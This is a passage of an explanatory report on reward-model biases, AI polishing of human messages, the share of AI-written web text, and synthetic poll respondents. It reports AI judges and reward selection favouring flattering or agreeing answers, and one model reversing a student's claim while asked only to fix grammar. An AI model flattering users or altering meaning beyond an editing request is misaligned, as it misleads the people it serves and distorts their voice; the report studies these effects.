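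The reward models favoured the version with more structure, such as a numbered list, 89.5% of the time, and people mostly made the same choices. But the models favoured the vaguer or more jargon-filled version much more often than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs that varied in vagueness or jargon.

Three commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Training is therefore more likely to favour flattery when a language model supplies the preferences, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback.

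Bharadwaj and colleagues also traced these preferences to the training data, where raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. They then trained the reward models further, adding examples in which the answer with an exaggerated feature was rejected. This reduced the average gap between how often the reward models and people chose such answers from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

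Mire and colleagues used a similar method to study dialect. They used a set of rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, from mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested scored the mainstream versions higher, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training with these reward models would therefore push a language model to answer in mainstream English.

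For 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two scored neither clearly higher. These pairs had no prompts, which may have affected the scores.

Some reward models may also have penalised awkward translations in both tests. In the first test, the dialect version was always the translation, and speakers had rated such translations as only moderately natural. In the second, people had translated the dialect originals into mainstream English. The evidence that reward models favour standard prose is suggestive, but less consistent than the evidence that they favour lists.

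### When post-training adds distress

Post-training does not always make models more cheerful. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families and found that the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma expressed more distress than its base model.

Base models can't follow a chat in the usual way, so the researchers gave both versions the same unfinished answers to continue. They cut some answers off after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, to see whether the model would introduce it. They cut others off at the first emotional expression, to see whether the model would keep expressing emotion. Because Gemma had written the original answers, another model paraphrased them first so that Gemma's style would not influence the result.

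Post-training increased Gemma's expressions of distress, so it does not push expressed emotion in the same direction in every model and situation. The test measured how Gemma behaved as an assistant, not how it imitates people on social media.

The type of reward may also affect tone. When a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, a cheerful tone doesn't increase the reward. Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which might be one reason why the two reasoning models in the simulated chatrooms were less positive than the other six. Those two also differ in other ways, so this is a guess.

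### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the explanations from the most direct experimental evidence to the least.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data teach reward models to favour certain styles | Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data, and the scores changed | Causal, but only for scores |
| Selecting answers by reward increases agreement with the user | Shapira and colleagues selected from more answers, and agreement rose where the scores favoured it | Causal, but for agreement and not tone |
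| Reward models favour mainstream English | Mire and colleagues changed only the dialect, with mixed results on human-written pairs | Causal in design, but translation may explain part of it |
| Raters favour familiar wording | Zhang and colleagues compared answers of equal correctness | Correlational, with one control |
| Raters favour positive answers | Bian and colleagues found a difference, but Oprea and Bâra found almost none | Correlational and disputed |
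| Filters remove hostile and informal text | Known errors of toxicity detectors | Inference |

The word scores from Christian and colleagues fall between the causal and correlational results. The researchers controlled the question and tested every token, so the scores show how the reward models respond to each word. But positive and negative words differ in more than sentiment, and the researchers did not train a language model on the scores.

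The explanation for positive tone is plausible at each step but untested as a whole. A direct test would train two copies of the same base model on separate sets of preference data, both containing the same pairs of equally good answers. Raters would prefer the warmer answer in the first set and the flatter one in the second. If the copy trained on the first set then wrote more cheerful replies to the same posts on X, the preference data would be the cause.

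## Messages polished by AI: what readers can no longer tell about the writer

The resident who objects to the parking charge may write their own complaint and ask an assistant to tidy it up before they post it. Some of the words then come from a model that has learned to produce mild, standard prose. The council would still find out what the resident objects to, but perhaps not how angry they are.

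Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured what this kind of editing removes. They used tweets, comments, requests and short essays that people had already rated for six social signals: toxicity, politeness, distress, emotion intensity, empathy and irony. Sentiment and topic were controls, because polishing should not change them. They gave each message to four small open models with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." For comparison, they also machine-translated each message into German and back, which rewords a text but is not meant to improve it.

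### How much of each signal survives

The main readers in this experiment were also programs, one for each signal, trained on unedited messages. Let s be the human rating of the original message, r(m) the reader's score for the original and r(m′) its score for the polished version. Retention is then

retention = corr(r(m′), s) / corr(r(m), s)

For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 after Llama 3.1 8B had polished them, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%. (Irony, sentiment and topic are categories, so Chen and Chen used classification scores for them instead of correlations.)

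| | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | German and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens changed | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| Toxicity kept | 94% | 42% | 92% |
| Politeness kept | 97% | 67% | 89% |
| Distress kept | 101% | 86% | 98% |
| Emotion intensity kept | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Empathy kept | 105% | 95% | 100% |
| Irony kept | 101% | 101% | 97% |
| Sentiment kept | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Topic kept | 99% | 98% | 98% |

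Values slightly above 100% are within the margin of error. The other two models, both from the Qwen family, kept 76% and 90% of the toxicity signal.

Heavier editing generally removed more of the signal. Across 14 combinations of editor and request, changing another 10% of the tokens removed about 9.7 percentage points of the toxicity signal and 7.8 of the politeness signal, but less than one point for irony, empathy, sentiment or topic. Which words were changed also mattered. When Chen and Chen asked Llama to preserve the writer's exact tone, it still changed 37% of the tokens but kept 64% of the toxicity signal instead of 42%. A request to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation preserved 98%, and a request to sound more professional preserved 28%.

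### Less hostile, but still negative

Llama's edits removed most of the hostility but left the sentiment unchanged. "You idiots charged me twice!!!" and "I was charged twice and would like this corrected" are both negative messages about a payment, but only the first insults the reader. "More positive" is therefore too imprecise a description of polished messages. Researchers who measured only sentiment could conclude that nothing had changed.

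The sentiment result has limits of its own. The classifier had only three categories, so a message that went from furious to mildly annoyed would still count as negative. The sentiment test also used different messages from the toxicity test.

Retention can also stay high when every message shifts in the same direction, because it depends on whether the reader still ranks messages correctly. Distress shifted this way after Llama's edits. Scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations in the calmest fifth of messages and by 0.27 in the most distressed fifth, so the average increased while the differences between writers shrank.

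Polishing reduced toxicity mainly in the comments that were most toxic to begin with. Toxicity scores fell by 1.88 standard deviations in the most toxic fifth of comments and by only 0.16 in the least toxic fifth.

Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, repeated punctuation from 84% and intensifiers from 65%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. Style guides discourage most of the features it removed, which angry people use often. Llama also refused to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity test, nearly all of them hostile. Chen and Chen left these out of the main figures, but if they had counted each refusal as the polished message, retention would have fallen from 42% to 31%.

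### What a reader can learn to undo

If polishing made every message one point milder on a ten-point scale, a reader who knew this could add the point back. Chen and Chen call this a shift. But if "You idiots charged me twice!!!" and "Hi, I think you charged me twice" both become "I believe I was charged twice", the reader can't tell which writer was angry. Chen and Chen call this a collapse, and readers can't undo it even with practice.

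To separate the two, they retrained the readers on polished messages. For toxicity, the correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.345 to 0.533, still well short of the original 0.830. Retraining therefore closed

(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) = 39%

of the gap. For politeness it closed 54%. Chen and Chen also told a language model that an assistant had polished the messages and asked it to judge the original writer's feelings. This closed only 6% of that model's own toxicity gap.

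Some of the remaining 61% may not be a true collapse, because the reader model was retrained on at most 4,000 messages and a better one might recover more. No people read the polished messages, so it is also unclear how well a human moderator would do.

The ratings also describe the draft rather than the person who wrote it. Someone can swear cheerfully or insult a stranger in perfect English. A polished comment is less toxic, so a reader who gives it a low toxicity score has rated the text correctly, even though they have misjudged the writer.

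Polishing messages with AI can make it harder for a moderator to find hostile people. Chen and Chen simulated a reader who ranks writers by toxicity after a randomly chosen half have polished their messages with Llama. Of the writers who belonged in the most toxic tenth, the reader placed 73% of those who had not polished their messages there, but only 6% of those who had. On a real platform, how many hostile writers a moderator missed would depend on who chose to polish. Someone who wants to insult a stranger has little reason to ask for a politer version, unlike an angry customer who wants a refund.

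### Suggested replies, essays and reviews

By 2017, years before ChatGPT, suggested replies already made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail, according to Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*. They had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue and randomly decided who could use Google's suggestions. When one person used more suggestions, the other wrote more positively and rated that person as more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using suggestions rated that partner as less cooperative. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those without, so the evidence that the suggestions made conversations more positive is mixed.

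Newer assistants change much more. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues compared how students revised their own 86 essays about self-driving cars, from 2021, with how GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised them. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the student's claim by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

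Chen and Chen found that asking models to correct grammar was almost harmless, but they used short messages and different models. Abdulhai and colleagues also gave the models an expert's comments on each essay, which could have led them to change the substance. The comments can't be the whole explanation, since the changes in emotional vocabulary were even larger without them.

The same team asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without a model. These heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. They had chosen how much to rely on the model, so people with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

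Abdulhai and colleagues compared real reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. The reviews classified as AI-generated gave scores a full point higher on average. Differences in paper quality can't explain this, because both reviews in each pair were of the same paper, but lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

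Editing also makes writers sound more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three older models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT. They report that the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%, although it rose in one test. In 87% of cases, the rewritten text had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original, which they interpret as preserved meaning. That interpretation may be too generous, because swapping "drawbacks" and "benefits", as Claude Haiku's edit did, changes very few words but reverses the claim.

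Sourati and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, personality and political affiliation from people's writing. When AI rewrote the text, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by about 6 points out of 100 on average. Age predictions fell most, from 35 to 26, when guessing would score 24. The classifiers erred more often towards labelling writers as older, male or Democrats. But they were trained only on unedited text, so retraining them on rewritten text might recover some of the loss.

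This trend began before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well classifiers could identify researchers' native languages from their papers. F1 scores fell by 10 to 12 points over time, and the largest drop came with the rise of neural machine translation around 2016. The further drop after chatbots arrived was not statistically significant.

### How much online text AI has written or edited

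In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that by late 2024, about 18% of the text of US financial complaints and up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases showed signs of AI assistance. The figure for complaints is striking because an angry customer's tone is part of the message.

The most recent figures for social media come from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Users of Pangram's browser extension agreed to share results for about a million posts they had seen, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The table shows the percentage that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated from April to June 2026, as reported by The Decoder.

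| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These figures leave out posts of fewer than 50 words, which are hard to classify and include most replies on X. They also leave out posts that a person wrote and a model only edited, which made up another 23% of long articles on X.

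Estimates for the whole web depend on what researchers count. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though Pew Research Center cautions that dated pages are not a random sample of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated 24% for pages in all languages in August 2026. Their estimate may be higher than the 10% figure partly because they corrected for detector errors, including missed AI text.

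*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an average positive sentiment score of 0.70 for websites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text, compared with 0.34 for other sites. But the two groups of sites may have different purposes. If companies use AI for advertisements and people write their own complaints, AI text will look more positive even if the models don't make writing more positive.

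*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by comparing LinkedIn posts by the same author. Posts with more AI writing were very slightly less positive, with a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between a post with no detected AI writing and a fully generated one. LinkedIn posts may already be so upbeat that a model can hardly make them more positive.

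Findings from Reddit fit the polishing results better. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) found that AI-generated comments in discussion forums expressed more admiration and less conflict than human ones, but also less support for other users. Even on Reddit, then, it would be only partly right to call the AI comments "more positive".

### When the human baseline is partly AI

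Researchers judge a simulation by comparing it with text that they assume people wrote. If some of that text came from a model, the simulation will seem more realistic than it is. Suppose that people's posts have an average tone of −0.3 and a model's posts 0.1, a gap of 0.4. If a similar model wrote 40% of the supposedly human posts, their average rises to 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.1 = −0.14, and the gap shrinks to 0.24. In general, if a share p of the human set comes from such a model,

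measured gap = (1 − p) × true gap

AI-generated messages mislabelled as human can also lower a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose a test set contains 100 simulated replies and 100 supposedly human ones, 30 of which are AI-generated. A perfect detector would label those 30 correctly, but the researcher would count them as mistakes and report an accuracy of 85%.

Polished messages cause a subtler error, because the dataset loses mainly its most hostile messages. A simulated customer who is too polite would then match real customers whose complaints were polished. Fine-tuning a model on such complaints would teach it that angry people write this way, and testing it on more complaints from the same source would not reveal the mistake.

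Studies of social media differ in how much AI-written text their human samples are likely to contain. The YouTube comments that Tripto and colleagues used and the tweets in *When Detection Fails* are older than ChatGPT, so both studies largely avoid the problem. Münker and colleagues collected their posts in the first half of 2023, when chatbots were new. La Cava and colleagues estimate that AI wrote no more than 1.3% of comments in r/politics in any month up to the end of 2024. They considered only long comments and counted only near-certain cases, and a slightly looser threshold doubled their overall estimate, but contamination on this scale could hardly change an average. A benchmark built from LinkedIn posts in 2026 would probably contain much more AI text. Survey researchers face the same problem when participants paste answers from a chatbot.

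A researcher who picks the most successful posts as examples of human writing will tend to pick more AI text. Wu and colleagues found that an author's posts received about 1.5% more reactions and comments for each 0.1 increase in a detector's AI score, which runs from 0 to 1. Over the whole range, the increase is about 16%, mostly because the AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links.

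How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. A simulation of LinkedIn in 2026 should include the polished posts, because users see them. Measuring how angry people are about a policy requires text that no model has softened. Older posts provide it, but they lack current events and slang. A detector can filter recent posts, but it misses lightly edited messages and may wrongly remove posts by people who write formally. The remaining posts could then be rougher than what people actually write, so a simulation compared with them would seem less realistic than it is.

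## Synthetic respondents in opinion polls: the Pew test of 2026 and other trials

People answer most poll questions by picking an option from a list, which leaves no room for tone or typing errors. Some pollsters now use synthetic respondents instead, which are language models that answer survey questions as if they were particular people. The options these models pick can still misrepresent the public.

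### From a profile to a percentage

To create a synthetic poll, researchers usually take data about a sample of real people, often from an earlier study, and insert each person's details into a prompt template, according to Sawtooth Software, which makes survey tools. For example, a prompt might read, "You are a 52-year-old woman from Ohio. You attend church every week and voted for Trump in 2024. Do you approve of the president's performance?" The model's choice becomes that respondent's answer. A synthetic respondent built to copy one real person is called a digital twin.

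The researcher then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population. If yᵢ is 1 for "approve" and 0 for any other answer, and wᵢ is the respondent's weight, the estimated share is

share = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In a 2025 test, Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, compared 1,500 synthetic answers with 1,500 human ones and weighted both sets the same way. For example, if three respondents with weights of 1, 1 and 2 answer yes, no and yes, the weighted share answering yes is (1 + 2) / 4 = 75%.

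Synthetic respondents are attractive mainly because they cost far less than human ones. In *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, Tewari notes that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, and that fewer people now respond to surveys. Researchers could also use a model to pretest a questionnaire, for example to find a confusing question before paying anyone to answer it.

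Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict how participants in a large American election study had voted. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of this research, the predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94 but failed for independents. This exception suggests that the predictions relied largely on party loyalty, since a person's party usually predicts their vote.

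Researchers later used digital twins to extend the idea to other questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Twins built from it matched 72% of the answers the researchers had held back. This was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies that the human rate was only about 82%. The paper warns that such evidence comes from a narrow set of known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

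### The Pew test

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Chapekis, Lau and colleagues at Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. The twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

Chapekis and colleagues also found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew has a stake in the question because it conducts human surveys and considers speaking to the public essential to measuring opinion, but other researchers have found similar problems with small groups.

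A large error in one group can have little effect on the overall result. If a group makes up 12% of the sample and the model is wrong about it by 15 points, the overall result moves by only 1.8 points. FlowingData reports that in Verasight's 2025 test, the error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump.

Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that synthetic respondents were substantially less accurate for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, although some advocates hope they will be most useful for people whom pollsters struggle to reach. A model that relies on what is typical of Black voters and what is typical of Republicans has little basis for predicting a Black Republican's answers when the two conflict.

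### When the average is right and the spread is wrong

Synthetic answers can have the wrong average, too little spread or overly large gaps between groups. In an invented example, five drivers and five people without a car rate a new parking charge from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

| Set of answers | Drivers | People without a car | Average | Gap between groups | Standard deviation |
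|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Shifted average | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Reduced spread | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated gap | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.50 |

A pollster who checked only the average would approve the last two sets. Two of the ten real people strongly oppose the charge, but nobody does in the set with reduced spread, so a council relying on that set would not expect an organised protest.

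The set with the exaggerated gap resembles what Pew found. Everyone within a group agrees, and the groups are much further apart than in reality. The set's standard deviation is higher than the real one, so a researcher who measured spread only across the whole sample would conclude that the synthetic public was too diverse. Recht (2026) describes the same problem in *Frontiers in Making up People*, writing that studies of synthetic samples "find no diversity inside the made-up categories of people".

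A model can produce this pattern by giving the most likely answer for each profile. Suppose that 60% of drivers and 40% of other people oppose the charge, and that the two groups are equally large. If the model estimates these shares correctly but always gives the most likely answer, all drivers oppose the charge and nobody else does. Total opposition is still 50%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100. Random sampling should in principle prevent this, but instruction-tuned models often repeat one option even when their choices should be evenly spread.

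Uncommon answers disappear for the same reason. If 3% of every group would say "don't know", that is never anyone's most likely answer, so the synthetic total is zero. In Verasight's 2025 test, about 3% of people chose "don't know" and the models almost never did. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* identifies answer options that more than 5% of people selected and the model selected less than 1% of the time. A researcher who used a model to pretest a questionnaire might drop an option that many people need.

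Synthetic polls can also understate differences between groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS and found that it pulled every party group towards an even split. Its answers were wrong by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but by 6.6 points overall, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

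How researchers collect the answers may explain part of this conflict. If a model gives a probability instead of one choice, and its probabilities are too close to 50%, it might put opposition to the charge at 55% among drivers and 45% among others. Averaging those probabilities shrinks the real gap of 20 points to 10. The studies also differed in their profiles and questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

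### Larger samples and repeated surveys

Adding more synthetic respondents does not solve the problem. For an evenly divided question, the standard error of a random sample of n people is √(0.25 / n), which is 2.2 percentage points for 500 people and 0.7 for 5,000. When Verasight increased the number of THESEUS agents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so almost all of the error was systematic. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help either, and some of them made the answers worse.

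Repeating a synthetic survey is an equally poor test of accuracy. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They compared three human samples with 21 synthetic ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples came to match one another well, but they matched the human samples less well.

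Stable results also depend on keeping the prompt unchanged. When Kennedy and colleagues gave a model the same facts about each respondent in the same words but in a different order, the overall result could shift by more than ten points. A pollster has no obvious reason to prefer one order, and could choose whichever gives the result they want.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections offer a stricter test, because a model that forecasts the result beforehand can't have seen it in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) covers 14 competitive races. The researchers drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed table of the electorate, matched to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The team froze its forecasts five weeks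 before election day and compared them with preliminary results and polling averages from the same date.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. It combines a lean that all races share with errors that vary between races:

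RMSE² = lean² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

The second part is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the synthetic forecasts and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5.1 points, for the polls. About half of the synthetic forecasts' disadvantage therefore came from their stronger Republican lean. Nobody could have subtracted that lean in advance, but the calculation shows that the synthetic forecasts ranked the states' races almost as well as the polls did.

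Both methods leaned the same way, so voters may have moved towards the Democrats in the last five weeks. The synthetic electorate may have leaned further because it was modelled on 2024. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are harder to infer from their party or past vote. It usually got the direction of differences between groups right (a correlation of 0.79 with a large survey of voters) but understated their size.

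Verasight sells the human surveys that synthetic respondents would replace, so its result serves its commercial interest. However, its own figures show only a modest lead for polls over a method that used no interviews, with a difference of 1.9 points over 14 races and one more winner called correctly.

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), a trial by political scientists on the 2026 House elections, produced an error in the other direction. The personas had biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news, and they worked through several steps to decide whether to vote and for whom. Compared with personas that had only demographic details, they moved the estimate towards the Democrats, as the polls suggested, but too far. They gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, when the polling average was 8.7.

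The 10-point miss is measured against the polling average, not the election result. If House polls had leaned Republican by as much as the Senate polls did, the true lead would have been about 12.5 points, and the synthetic estimate would have missed it by about 6. Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias and say that their trial does not settle how accurate the method is.

### Results in favour of synthetic samples

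Models do best on questions that pollsters ask often. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A model's training data may include hundreds of polls on presidential approval, so its accuracy there doesn't show that it could measure opinion on new topics, such as a law announced last week, where a new poll is most useful.

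StatSocial, which sells digital twins, reports better results. Its *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* gives an average error of 3.3 points against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, compared with 5 to 6 points for human panels that anyone can join. Published benchmarks have the same weakness as familiar questions, because a model's training data may include them.

Forecasts of experiments provide stronger support. Recht, otherwise a sceptic, calls language models excellent at prediction and cites work by Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the outcomes of preregistered trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. Models can predict the effect of a treatment well even though they perform poorly in polls. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%, and a model predicts a rise from 60% to 65%. Both of its levels are 10 points too high, but the predicted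 effect of 5 points is exactly right because the errors cancel out.

Recht also questions whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. An election produces a vote count, so a forecast can be right even if nobody was interviewed. No such count exists for what the public thinks of drones, so a human survey is the only available standard. Human surveys also have faults, including participants who paste in answers from a chatbot. Pew Research Center calculates that a hypothetical fraudster using AI could earn $30,000 a month from surveys open to anyone, but only $22 a month from Pew's own panel, whose members Pew selects and only occasionally invites to take surveys.

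### How far idealised communication explains the errors

The political results do not follow the pattern a positivity skew would produce, in which synthetic respondents approve of too much and complain too little. The best model in Verasight's 2025 test overstated disapproval of Trump. The synthetic voters of 2026 leaned too far towards the Republicans in one trial and too far towards the Democrats in the other. On most political questions, neither answer is more polite.

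Idealisation is more likely to matter when one answer makes the respondent look good. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues gave several chatbots a standard personality questionnaire and varied the number of questions presented at once. When more questions were presented together, the chatbots' answers moved towards the desirable end of each scale, such as more extraversion and less neuroticism. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, a very large shift. The experiment used older models that were not playing a described person, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a synthetic poll.

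People also give pollsters flattering answers, for instance by saying they voted when they stayed at home. A synthetic respondent that gave equally idealised answers could therefore match the survey perfectly, even though both misstated what people do. Comparing the two sets of answers could reveal a skew in the model, but researchers would need records of behaviour, such as turnout figures, to detect one in the survey itself.

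Post-training may distort closed answers in other ways. According to *AI-generated survey data*, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that training on human feedback made models' opinions less representative of the American public. The loss of uncommon answers resembles the loss of variety across texts, and the exaggerated gaps resemble the results for simulated partisans on X. The distortions in polls therefore share some causes with idealised text, but a pleasant tone is probably not the main one.

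Tone and style matter again when a poll asks open-ended questions. A real resident asked why they oppose the parking charge might type "rip off", while a synthetic one might write two balanced sentences about cost, fairness and local shops. The researcher would record one reason for the person and three for the model. The answers flagged as AI-written in the drone survey had the same fault. If the researcher also scored the answers for anger, the model's mild wording would affect the result, even if its answer to the closed question was correct.

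In simulated focus groups, models also tend to agree with each other too readily. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Claudio Novelli advises political parties not to use such groups to find out how voters feel. He accepts them for internal brainstorming, but not for a decision such as whether to join an alliance. He adds that models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, and that outliers can change other people's minds.

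### Correction with a small human sample

A pollster can combine many synthetic answers with a few human ones. Suppose that 10,000 digital twins answer a question, and that the pollster then interviews 400 of the people they copy, chosen at random. Let H be the average answer of the 400 people, s the average answer of their twins and S the average of all 10,000 twins. The corrected estimate is

H + b × (S − s)

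where b determines how much weight the twins receive. If 49% of the people support the charge, compared with 56% of their own twins and 58% of all twins, the corrected figure is 51% when b is 1. The twins exaggerate support by 7 points, but this no longer matters, because the formula uses only the difference between two groups of twins.

The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins. With the best choice of b and a very large number of twins, n interviews are worth about as much as

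n / (1 − ρ²)

interviews without twins. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, twins that are right 72% of the time, and equally likely to err in either direction, have a correlation of 2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44. The 400 interviews are then worth about 496. Twins that were right 90% of the time would make them worth about 1,111. If b is simply set to 1, the twins help only when the correlation is above 0.5, and otherwise make the estimate less precise than the interviews alone.

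This method can correct a shifted average. It can also restore the missing 3% who say "don't know" if it is applied to each answer option separately, but it can't identify them among the people who weren't interviewed. It helps least with the groups that models get most wrong. A group that makes up 12% of the public would supply only about 48 of the 400 interviews, so the estimate for that group would have a standard error of about 7 points.

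Researchers can also ask each person some of the questions and have a model predict the rest. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested this on answers from 500 people about automated cars and from 426 people about light electric vehicles. Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small received about 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers and predicted the rest.

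The researchers compared the models with a much simpler method that uses only embeddings. It turns every possible answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that automated cars would be fun", and picks the one closest in meaning to an answer the person has already given. It needs no knowledge of cars or people to predict that someone who agreed that automated cars would be fun will also agree that they would be enjoyable.

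To score the predictions, they used a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared distance from the real answers) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the survey on automated cars, all three models beat the simple method at every stage. In the other survey, none reliably beat it when only 20% of the answers were known. Gemini beat it at 50% and 80%, and GPT only at 50%.

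The simple method sometimes did better at preserving how answers to different questions vary together. With 20% of the answers known, its better version scored 0.95 out of 1 on this measure for light electric vehicles, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for the language models. For automated cars, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for the language models. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with a major American survey on 52 attitudes and found that the models distorted these relationships.

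The survey on automated cars is public, so the models may have been trained on its data, but the survey on light electric vehicles is not. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that when models have not been trained on a survey's data and have few known answers to work from, they may rely on the similarity between questions. The filled-in answers also contained systematic errors on individual questions, which a pollster could correct only by asking some real people the same questions.
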